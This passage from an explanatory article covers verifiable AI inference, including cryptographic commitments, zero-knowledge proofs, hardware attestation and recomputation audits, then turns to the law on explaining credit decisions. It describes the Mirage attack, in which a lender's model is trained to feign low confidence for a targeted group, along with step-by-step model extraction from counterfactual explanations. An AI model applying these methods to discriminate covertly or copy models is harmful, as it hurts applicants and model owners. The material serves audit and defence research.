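Preventing copying and allowing audits conflict less than they seem to. For an open model, the probabilities give a copier nothing that the published weights don't, so its provider has little reason to withhold them. For a closed model, they would help copiers a great deal and auditors less, because an auditor has no local copy to compare with and can at most check a reseller against the official service. Auditors also need probabilities less than they did in 2025. Mei and colleagues usually detected a 10% share of substituted answers from the text alone, which every customer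 receives anyway, and their 200 requests are a tiny fraction of the number in the copying campaigns that Anthropic reported.

A provider of a closed model could release token probabilities only to verified auditors. That would keep the probabilities from most people trying to copy the model, but the provider could then identify the auditors' requests and send only those to the genuine model.

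## Proving which models ran without publishing them

If a provider can spot audits, passing one is weak evidence about its other answers. It can offer better evidence by fixing its models in advance and letting customers check individual answers against them. The check can use a mathematical proof, a signature from secure hardware or a partial repeat of the computation. Proofs require the least trust but by far the most computation.

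### Fixing a model with a commitment

A commitment is a short published value that ties its publisher to one set of hidden data. Suppose the lender from the scoring example wants to commit to model A, whose secret numbers are 2, −1 and −1. It runs them through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string, and publishes the string. Nobody knows how to find two inputs that produce the same string, so if the lender later claimed to have used other numbers, the hash of those numbers wouldn't match the published string.

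If the lender hashed only the three numbers, a competitor could hash one combination after another until the string matched. The lender therefore adds a long random number before hashing and keeps it secret. A provider serving a large network needs a random number too, even though the network has too many weights to guess. Without it, anyone could hash the published weights of popular open models and find out whether the provider is serving one of them.

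For a large network, the provider can split the weights into blocks and build a Merkle tree. It hashes each block, then combines the hashes in pairs, hashing each pair until one hash is left, and publishes that hash. To show that a block is one of about a million in the tree, the provider reveals the block and the 20 other hashes needed to compute the final hash. The customer computes it and checks that it matches the published one.

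A commitment alone proves nothing about an answer, since the lender could commit to model A and answer with model B.

### Proving one answer

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the provider proves that it knows weights that match the commitment, and that running them on this question gives this answer. The provider needs the weights, the question, the answer and every intermediate number in the computation to make the proof. The customer can check it with only the commitment, the question, the answer and the proof. The weights and intermediate numbers stay hidden from the customer. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) points out that the question is not hidden from the provider, which has to read it to answer it.

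The customer can check billions of multiplications without repeating them. Most of a network's computation is long sums of products, and many systems verify these with the sumcheck protocol, which Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. Suppose the provider claims that the values $g(0,0)$, $g(0,1)$, $g(1,0)$ and $g(1,1)$ of a polynomial $g$ add up to $v$.

1. The provider sends $s_1(X) = g(X,0) + g(X,1)$, a polynomial in one variable. The customer checks that $s_1(0) + s_1(1) = v$.
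2. The customer replies with a random number $r_1$. The provider now has to justify $s_1(r_1)$, which is a sum of two numbers instead of four.
3. The provider sends $s_2(X) = g(r_1, X)$. The customer checks that $s_2(0) + s_2(1) = s_1(r_1)$ and picks a random $r_2$.
4. Only the single value $g(r_1, r_2)$ is left, and the provider proves it from its commitments.

If the total is false, the provider can pass step 1 only by sending a false polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so if $r_1$ comes from two billion possible values, the false one has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing the round. Practical systems use far more values. Each round halves the number of terms, so a billion terms take 30 rounds. In practice, a hash of everything sent so far replaces the customer's random numbers, so the provider can write the whole proof alone. To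 make the proof zero-knowledge, the provider also masks what it sends with random values.

For steps in a network that are not sums of products, both sides use a table of all valid input-output pairs, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table.

### What proofs cost

In November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype that it built with two universities and the company StarkWare. The table compares FlashProve with two other systems, each running on one graphics processor.

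| System | Weights in the model | Tokens proved per second | Size of one proof | Hides the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2.6 | under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 44 | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | 110 | 19 MB | Yes |

Progress has been fast, although the speeds are only roughly comparable because the hardware and settings differ. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model that FlashProve handles at 110 tokens per second. The company Attestable reports 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-weight model, but noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* found in August that Attestable had released nothing that would let outsiders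 repeat the test.

Proving is still much slower than answering. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times the ordinary computation per graphics processor, and 94 times at the heaviest load. Before the first proof, the provider must commit to the weights, which takes 39 minutes. The commitment covers about 16 million requests. A customer can check a proof in 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor.

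In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports an overhead of 41 to 50 times, or 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits open models.

Both systems prove the outputs of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary floating-point results vary with the hardware and the other requests in a batch. On one test text, FlashProve's version chose a different next token from the original model at 6.8% of positions. If such differences were independent, only about one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched. An honest provider therefore could not attach exact proofs to the answers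 it sends now and would have to serve the whole-number model instead. That model need not be much worse. On two standard exams, Solberg's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals.

FlashProve is also limited to 1,024 tokens and does not cover random choice of words. By default, a proof covers one generated token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. FlashProve reaches its top speed only when it proves 24 requests together, which takes nearly four minutes.

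### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware is a much faster way to prove which model ran. The processor holds a signing key that the machine's operator cannot read. It hashes the software it loads, runs it in protected memory, and signs a report containing the hash and a random number from the customer. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the expected one. If the software also hashes the weights as it loads them, the report can tie an answer to a committed model without revealing the model.

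On Nvidia's H100 graphics processors, the slowdown comes mainly from encrypting data that moves to and from the main processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, a 2026 benchmark of the next generation, found that changes to software and settings let protected models run almost as fast as unprotected ones.

Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the customer has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and its ability to stop secrets from leaking through timing or power use. The protection also varies by processor. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 leaves its own memory and its direct links to other H100s unencrypted, gaps that Nvidia's B100 closes. If a provider designs its own processors, trusting the signature means trusting the provider.

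A customer cannot tell what software a hash stands for if that software is secret, so the provider must also publish the software around the model or let a trusted auditor inspect it.

### Recomputing part of the work

An auditor with a copy of the model can check an answer by repeating the computation. But the model normally chooses words with some randomness, so the repeat can give a different answer, which is why the outside audits compared whole distributions of answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) removes most of the randomness by having the provider and the auditor use the same random seed.

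Suppose the model is about to name a city. The auditor's copy gives "Paris" a score of 5.0 and "Lyon" 4.0, and the seed adds noise of 0.3 and 0.9, for totals of 5.3 and 4.9. The model should therefore write "Paris". If the provider's answer has "Lyon", the auditor records a discrepancy of 0.4. If the totals had been 5.301 and 5.300, the discrepancy would be only 0.001, and ordinary rounding differences could have caused the switch. The auditor averages these discrepancies over many tokens.

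In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, more than 98% of an honest provider's tokens matched the auditor's exactly. With 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. It adds no work for the provider, and the auditor can process a finished answer three to five times faster than the provider generated it. For a closed model, though, the provider would have to give the auditor the weights.

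TOPLOC, an older method, has the provider send a fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the network's last layer. An auditor recomputes those values from the text. Karvonen and colleagues object that a matching fingerprint shows only that the named model has processed the text. A provider could have a smaller model write the answer and then run that answer once through the named model, which is much faster than having the named model write it. They also found that TOPLOC misses small changes such as compression.

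Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, avoid repeating the whole computation. The provider commits to the value of every unit in the network. The customer picks an output unit at random and checks that its value $a_j$ follows from the units that feed it:

$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}a_i\Big),$$

where the $w_{ij}$ are committed weights and $\phi$ is a fixed function. The customer then picks one of those feeding units at random, checks it in the same way, and continues back to the input. Testing isolated units would work less well, because the values from a wrong model tend to look inconsistent only in the late layers. The provider needs milliseconds instead of minutes, but each check reveals some weights. The security also rests on experiments. Substituted models always failed the test, and so did the forgeries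 that Anchuri and colleagues tried, but nobody has proved that a cleverer forgery would fail too.

Song combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs. The provider runs its ordinary floating-point model, commits to the values it computed, and proves that a random sample of the steps is correct, allowing for rounding. If a share $\sigma$ of the computation is wrong, $k$ random checks all miss it with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$. For $\sigma = \frac{1}{2}$ and $k = 105$, that is $2^{-105}$. The probability must be this small because the provider picks the sample by hashing its own commitment, and can try again with a new commitment if the sample would expose an error. Even after $2^{64}$ attempts, its chance of escaping detection is at most $2^{-41}$.

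At this setting, a provider could still skip just under half of the work on every answer. Lowering the share it could skip to 10% takes 691 checks instead of 105, and 6.6 times as much work to prove. The prototype is slow, taking 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. Part of the argument that it hides the weights is also unfinished.

### An illustration: three committed models and a sealed draw

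In the following hypothetical design, the cheque-reading provider can hide which network answered while proving that it followed its own rule. Suppose the perceptron is the cheapest of the three networks to run, so the provider is tempted to use it too often.

Before the service opens:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to each network and to a secret key. It also commits to the selection rule, here by simply publishing it: each network answers a third of queries.
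2. An auditor chooses test images after seeing the commitments, so that the provider cannot train the networks on them. The provider proves how accurate each network is on those images, say 99.1%, 98.3% and 98.7%, and publishes a commitment to these figures or the figures themselves.

For each cheque:

3. The bank sends the scan $x$ and a fresh random number $n$.
4. The provider uses its secret key $k$ to compute a keyed hash $r = H_k(x, n)$, scaled to between 0 and 1. The convolutional network answers if $r$ is below a third, the perceptron if it is between one and two thirds, and the recurrent network otherwise.
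5. The provider returns the digit $y$ with a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a key $k$ and weights $W_i$ that match the commitments and satisfy

$$r = H_k(x, n), \qquad i = \text{rule}(r), \qquad y = f_{W_i}(x).$$

The bank learns that one of the three networks read the cheque under the published rule, but not which one. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated accuracy proofs like those in step 2 for models with private weights. For language models, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves the result of a test on text that an auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations for 512 tokens took 131 seconds.

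Both the provider and the bank must contribute to the draw. If the provider chose $r$ alone, it could pick a value that always selected the perceptron. If $r$ depended only on the bank's number, anyone with an account could work out the draw in advance. A fraudster could then try numbers until one selected the perceptron, and send that number with an image that fools the perceptron. Sable derives its randomness from the customer's number, which is fine because its choice of words isn't secret. In this design, the provider fixes its key before it sees the bank's number, and the bank never sees the key.

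The provider can still cheat by pretending that a request failed whenever the draw selects an expensive network. To raise the cheap network's share of answers from $p$ to $q$, it has to drop a fraction $1 - p/q$ of all requests. Going from a third to a half means failing one request in three, which the bank would notice, but going from 33.3% to 35% means failing fewer than one in 20. The bank can counter this by resending the same scan with the same number, which produces the same draw, so the provider gains nothing from the failure unless it never answers.

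Reusing the number also gives the bank a consistent answer. If a cheque leads to a dispute, the provider can prove which network read it without revealing any other draws.

Response times would still give clues about which network was drawn unless the provider held every answer until the slowest network would have finished. The proof could also reveal the draw, because FlashProve hides a model's weights but not its design, and the three networks have different designs. To prevent this, the provider could compute all three answers inside the proof and select one there, but that would take roughly three times the work or more. Song adds that a proof's size, arrival time and failures must not depend on anything secret. The provider could meet the timing requirement by sending all proofs at a fixed hour each night, if the bank can wait that long to discover cheating.

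A fraudster can still recognise a network by an image that only that network misclassifies, or request new draws with new numbers.

Secure hardware could run the same design with much less computation. An attested program would hold the networks, the key and the rule, and sign each answer without naming the network. The bank would have to trust the hardware manufacturer as well as the mathematics.

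### When the committed model feigns uncertainty

A provider can follow every step of such a protocol with a model it built to mistreat some users. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender whose model makes no decision when its confidence is low. Applicants left undecided face extra paperwork or a slow manual review, and many give up. A lender that wants to avoid a certain group can train its model to have low confidence in its predictions for that group, and regulators will see few outright rejections.

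Their attack, Mirage, trains the model normally on most people. For the target group, it trains the model to give the correct label a probability of

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C},$$

where $C$ is the number of labels, and to share the rest equally among the other labels. With two labels and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the correct label gets 60% and the wrong one 40%. If the lender declines to decide below 70%, it turns away nearly everyone in the group.

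Rabanser and colleagues tested an attack on a set of loan records, targeting people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted to borrow for home improvements. The model's overall accuracy was 91.7% before the attack and 91.8% after it, so an audit of accuracy would have found nothing. The researchers also prove that a lender can alter a network to shift its confidence on any chosen region of inputs without changing it elsewhere. A proof of inference would not reveal the alteration, because the lender can commit to the altered network and honestly prove every answer it gives.

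Confidential Guardian checks calibration instead, meaning whether the model is right as often as its confidence implies. If a well-calibrated model is 60% confident about each of 100 applicants, it should be right about 60 of them. Under Mirage it might be right about 94. The check works as follows:

1. The lender commits to its model, and the auditor supplies reference cases with known outcomes.
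2. The lender proves in zero knowledge what the model predicts for each case and how confident it is.
3. Inside the proof, the lender groups the cases by confidence and computes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group.
4. The auditor learns only whether every gap is below an agreed limit.

On the loan records, the gap at the targeted confidence level was 11 points, compared with 34 in the example. It was presumably smaller because the same group of cases included people for whom the model's low confidence was genuine.

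Checking one loan applicant took 0.42 seconds on a laptop. For a large image classifier, Rabanser and colleagues estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per image, so a test with 1,000 images would take almost four days.

A lender can make the attack harder to detect by choosing a larger $\varepsilon$, but this also makes the targeted applicants harder to separate from applicants the model is confident about. A failed check does not prove bad intent, because models are often badly calibrated by accident. A cheating lender can also pass the check if the auditor's reference cases include few people from the targeted group.

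### Test data and steps outside the proof

Accuracy proofs depend on their test data in the same way. In the cheque design, the provider can truthfully prove that the perceptron reads 98.3% of test images correctly, even though it correctly reads only 2% of images altered to fool it. The bank's scans may also be more creased or smudged than the auditor's. An auditor could add altered and damaged images to the test, but someone has to choose them, and the proof cannot show that the choice was sensible.

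A proof also covers only the steps the provider wrote into it. The cheque service could have a filter that rejects scans from certain branches before they reach the router, and every answer it did give would still pass. Solberg notes that if a provider cuts a reply short, FlashProve accepts it as a complete, shorter reply. Sable avoids this by including the stopping rule in the proof. Song's design covers hidden instructions and hidden reasoning, but it does not check whether information from outside tools is true. Its first version also leaves out text written by other models, such as summaries of the reasoning.

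Neither a model label nor a proof that covers only the weights would reveal an added instruction to answer badly. If the commitment also covers instructions, the provider can't add one later, but it could have included one from the start. If Anthropic had committed to the whole pipeline of Claude Fable 5, including the hidden safeguard, every weakened answer would have come with a valid proof. Customers would have known that the pipeline had not changed since the commitment, but not that it contained the safeguard.

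## Explaining a decision without exposing the model

Someone who is refused a loan wants to know why, so that they can correct a mistake, improve their chances or contest the refusal. A proof that a committed model made the decision is of little use to them. But every reason the lender gives also reveals information about its model, and a competitor can collect reasons by submitting many applications.

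### What a counterfactual gives away

A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "if your income had been 2,000 higher, you would have been accepted". Applicants can act on it, but it also marks a point on the decision boundary, where refusals turn into approvals.

The lender's model A approves an applicant with income $x_1$ and debt $x_2$ when $2x_1 - x_2 - 1$ is above zero, so it refuses someone with an income of 0.5 and a debt of 1. Suppose the lender explains the refusal by reporting the closest point on the boundary by straight-line distance, an income of 0.9 and a debt of 0.8. The change is +0.4 in income and −0.2 in debt. The shortest path to a line meets it at a right angle, so the two weights must be in the ratio 2 to −1, and the boundary must pass through the reported point. This one explanation reveals every decision the model will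 make, though not its scores. A copier who saw only approvals and refusals needed twelve queries to find a single point on this boundary to within a thousandth.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one such counterfactual is enough to copy a linear model with any number of features. The result depends on how the lender measures distance. If the lender instead adds up the changes in each feature, the closest point for the same applicant is an income of 1 with the debt unchanged. That gives a point on the boundary but not its slope, so the copier needs more counterfactuals.

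| What the service returns | Queries to find the boundary of a linear model with $p$ features |
| --- | --- |
| Approval or refusal only | Depends on the precision wanted |
| Full score | $p+1$ |
| Closest counterfactual, straight-line distance | 1 |
| Closest counterfactual, sum of the changes | At most $p+1$ |

A lender can also build a safety margin into its advice, so that the advice still holds if the applicant's figures shift slightly. This helps applicants but hardly protects the model. Otto and colleagues show that the copier then needs just one extra ordinary query for each counterfactual.

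These proofs assume that the lender always returns the exact closest point and that every feature can take any value. In practice, a lender would round the amount in its letter and would not suggest an impossible change, such as a lower age.

Decision trees have jagged boundaries, so one counterfactual reveals less about them. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) shows how to copy them piece by piece. Suppose income and debt both run from 0 to 1, forming a square. The copier asks about the centre of the square and learns that the closest point with a different decision has a debt of 0.4. The copier splits the square at that debt, then repeats the process in each part, looking for counterfactuals only inside that part. If a part contains none, everyone in it gets the same decision. The copy is exact once no parts are left to check.

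If the tree uses $s_i$ different thresholds on feature $i$, this takes at most

$$2\prod_i (s_i+1) - 1$$

queries, which is 17 for two thresholds on income and two on debt. The worst case grows quickly, to about 121 million for ten features with five thresholds each, but real trees divide up far less of the space. On datasets that included credit decisions, the attack needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than an older method that also guarantees an exact copy. It does need a service that will search within a region the copier chooses. A refusal letter offers nothing like that, but a website that lets applicants mark which details they cannot change comes closer.

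Approximate counterfactuals are not necessarily safer than exact ones. An older kind of attack, from *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020), trains an ordinary model on the answers and counterfactuals it collects. Khouna and colleagues found that this attack made better copies from approximate counterfactuals than from exact ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, reports that offering several different counterfactuals also helps attackers copy the model, although applicants benefit from the choice. It adds that monitoring accounts for high numbers of queries becomes less useful as attacks need fewer queries.

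Some copies of a model would even help applicants. *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) points out that people could use a copy to estimate their chances without applying, which matters where each application can affect a credit score.

### A true reason that reveals less

Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, look for reasons that are true but say little about the model. They work with decision sets, which are lists of rules. Each rule is a set of conditions, and the lender refuses anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. Let $f_r$ be the conditions of a rule that the applicant meets. An explanation $e$, which is also a set of conditions the applicant meets, is faithful if

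$$f_r \subseteq e.$$

The explanation must therefore contain the whole rule, but it can add other conditions. If the true rule is "income under 5K", the lender may tell a 19-year-old that the reason was "income under 5K and age at most 20". The lender does refuse everyone who fits that description, but a competitor who reads it learns nothing about people over 20.

Zhong and colleagues argue that this explanation is faithful because the lender could split its rule in two, one for people up to 20 and one for everyone older, without changing any decision. The explanation would then exactly match one of the model's rules. An explanation doesn't have to be complete either. If the applicant is also unemployed, and the model has another rule for refusing unemployed people, the lender can give just one of the reasons and note that there may be others.

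The Faithful Defense method adds conditions to an explanation so that it matches as few people in the lender's data as possible. It also limits how many conditions the lender can add, because otherwise the lender could keep adding them until the explanation fitted only the applicant, making it true but useless.

Suppose 1,000 people in the data have an income under 5K, and the applicant is 19, rents a home and has savings under 5K. Of the 1,000, only 100 are 20 or younger, 400 rent and 700 have savings under 5K. The simplest version of the method adds one condition at a time:

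1. It adds "age at most 20", which excludes 900 people, more than either of the others.
2. It looks at the 100 who are left. If 90 of them rent but only 60 have savings under 5K, it adds the condition on savings, although renting would have excluded more of the original 1,000.

The explanation now fits 60 people instead of 1,000.

Their theorem shows that choosing which conditions to add to an explanation so that the fewest people match it is equivalent to the maximum coverage problem. A person stops matching the explanation by failing any one of the added conditions, so the fewest people match when the groups who fail each condition together cover the most people. This problem is hard to solve exactly, but adding one condition at a time always covers at least 63% as many people as the best choice would.

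The 63% guarantee applies to the number of people excluded, so it can still leave many more people than the best choice would. If the best choice would exclude 950 people and leave 50, the guarantee allows a choice that excludes 600 and leaves 400. Zhong and colleagues also offer an exact version, which usually takes seconds, while the simple one takes less than a tenth of a second.

Before working out a new explanation, the lender checks whether one it has already given fits the applicant, and if so, reuses it. Many similar applications then produce the same explanation.

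### How well it holds up

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three sets of credit data, with up to three added conditions. The attacker had 2,000 queries and knew how common each value was, but not how the values went together. They tried three ways of choosing queries:

- picking random applicants whom no earlier explanation covered;
- using active learning, which looks for the most informative applicants;
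- taking a refused applicant and moving one value just past the limit in the explanation, for example from an income of 5,000 to 5,001, starting with the features that explanations mentioned most.

The attacker then trained a copy on the answers and also used the explanations themselves as rules.

Against all three, the explanations covered fewer of the refused people in the test data than either the bare rules or rules with randomly added conditions. On two of the datasets, the copies were also usually less accurate, even after all 2,000 queries. Sometimes they were only about as accurate as copies made without any explanations. The advantage was less clear on the third dataset.

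The researchers also compared Faithful Defense with LIME, a popular method that explains a decision by fitting a simpler model around one case. LIME sometimes protected the model slightly better after the first 1,000 queries, but its explanations were often false. Used as rules, LIME's explanations rejected 20%, 16% and 3% of the people whom the three models accepted, while those from Faithful Defense rejected none.

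An attacker who knows how the method works could do better than these tests suggest. To check whether age mattered, the attacker resends the 19-year-old's application with the age changed to 21. If the service still refuses it, either age was padding or another rule also applies. Checking an explanation with four conditions takes only four such queries, which usually reveal the rule. The third strategy in the tests makes similar changes, but it trains a general-purpose learning method on the results instead of working out the rule from them. Against a determined attacker, the padding probably adds a few queries per rule.

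### What the applicant loses

"Income under 5K and age at most 20" is a faithful explanation for three different rules. The model might refuse everyone with a low income, everyone who is young, or only young people with a low income. In the first case, the applicant needs more income, and getting older won't help. In the second, more income won't help, and the applicant may have grounds for a discrimination complaint. In the third, earning more or getting older would be enough. An explanation with four conditions fits 15 possible rules.

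So the reason is true, but it suggests that age mattered when it did not. The same wording can also hide a decision based on age alone. A lender could reduce this problem by never adding age or other protected characteristics as padding, although it would then have fewer conditions to choose from. The applicant would still not know which condition to change.

This ambiguity protects the model, but it mostly hinders honest applicants. A competitor with access to the scoring service can change the age and query it again, which an honest applicant can't do.

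A counterfactual shows the applicant what would have been enough for a different decision, but it also gives a competitor an exact point on the model's decision boundary. That can reveal too much about a linear model, though it may be acceptable for a large forest of decision trees behind a service that allows few applications.

### When several models could have decided

Suppose the lender flips a coin for each application to choose between model A and its other model, B. For an applicant with a debt of 1, A requires an income above 1 and B requires an income above 1.5.

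An applicant with an income of 1.2 draws B and is refused. The lender explains that 0.3 more income would have been enough. That is true of B, but the service would have accepted the same application half the time, so the refusal also depended on the coin toss. If the applicant applies again, the chance of at least one approval in the next three attempts is about 88%. The lender's explanation doesn't reveal this, and people who can't apply repeatedly are at a disadvantage.

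Advice can fail in the other direction too. Someone with an income of 0.8 draws A and learns that 0.2 more would be enough. They raise their income by slightly more than that and apply again, but they are rejected if they draw B this time.

The lender could avoid this by giving only reasons that hold for every model in the pool. For the second applicant, that means asking for 0.7 more income, which satisfies both models but is more than A requires. With decision sets, the lender could combine a matching rule from each model into one explanation. This would be faithful to whichever model was used without revealing the draw, but it would be longer and vaguer. For the first applicant, no such reason exists because A would have approved the application, so an honest explanation has to mention the draw.

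The service could also assign each person to one model permanently. Advice based on model A then stays correct when the applicant returns with a higher income. But two people with identical finances can still get different decisions, and someone assigned to model B can't be assessed by A instead.

Explanations also make the pool easier to copy. If each model returns the closest counterfactual by straight-line distance, the copier needs one from A and one from B, which takes three queries on average. Copying both models from full scores took about 12 queries, but also gave the copier the scores.

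### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. Zhong and colleagues quote Rohit Chopra, then head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, as saying in 2022 that this right still applies in full when a company uses an algorithm it doesn't understand. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the lender to give the principal reasons, but Zhong and colleagues take the law to require complete faithfulness. Their example doesn't fit the law well, because age was not a reason for the refusal.

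The leading EU case is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), C-203/22. A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score that showed very good credit and said it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". It claimed that anything more was a trade secret.

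The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that significantly affect them. The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", clearly enough that the person can see which of their data the system used. A detailed account of every step does not meet this standard, and neither does a mathematical formula, because most people could not understand it. The company therefore doesn't have to publish its algorithm to explain a decision. The court suggested that it could be enough to say how much different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is close to a counterfactual, which can reveal a linear model in one answer.

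Padded reasons look doubtful under this ruling. If the model never uses age, an explanation that cites age misinforms the applicant about which data counted. A lender might respond by splitting its rule at age 20, as Zhong and colleagues describe, so that the model does use age. But a different age would still not have changed the result, and under the court's suggested approach the applicant should learn that.

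In the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a woman had received one result while the phone company had acted on another. The court said that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the result the phone company acted on, and that the woman was also entitled to an explanation of why the two differed. The case did not involve a pool of models, but by the same reasoning, a lender that draws from several models should explain the one it used to refuse an applicant. The draw is arguably part of the procedure it must explain too. The lender would have to record which model it used for each applicant.

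Trade secrets still get some protection. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, but the EU Court of Justice ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A lender can therefore argue for withholding its boundary or selection rule from applicants, but it must still disclose that information to the authority or court deciding the matter.

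The EU's AI Act also lets people ask whoever used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Credit scoring is on the act's list of high-risk uses. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right, so the GDPR takes precedence where it applies, as the consumer organisation BEUC notes in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). Article 86 should matter most when an employee makes the final decision with the help of a score, since the GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing.

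The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but in practice it covers no systems before December 2027. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gives the August date, and the act did become generally applicable that day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. But a week earlier, the EU had published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. For credit scoring and the other listed uses, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. The amendment did not postpone Article 86 itself, but according to a Council of the EU working paper on the proposal, no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply.

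Even then, Article 86 may not apply to every lender. The amended act covers systems already in use on that date only if their design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030. A private lender that keeps its old scoring model could stay outside Article 86 indefinitely, but the GDPR would still cover its fully automated refusals.
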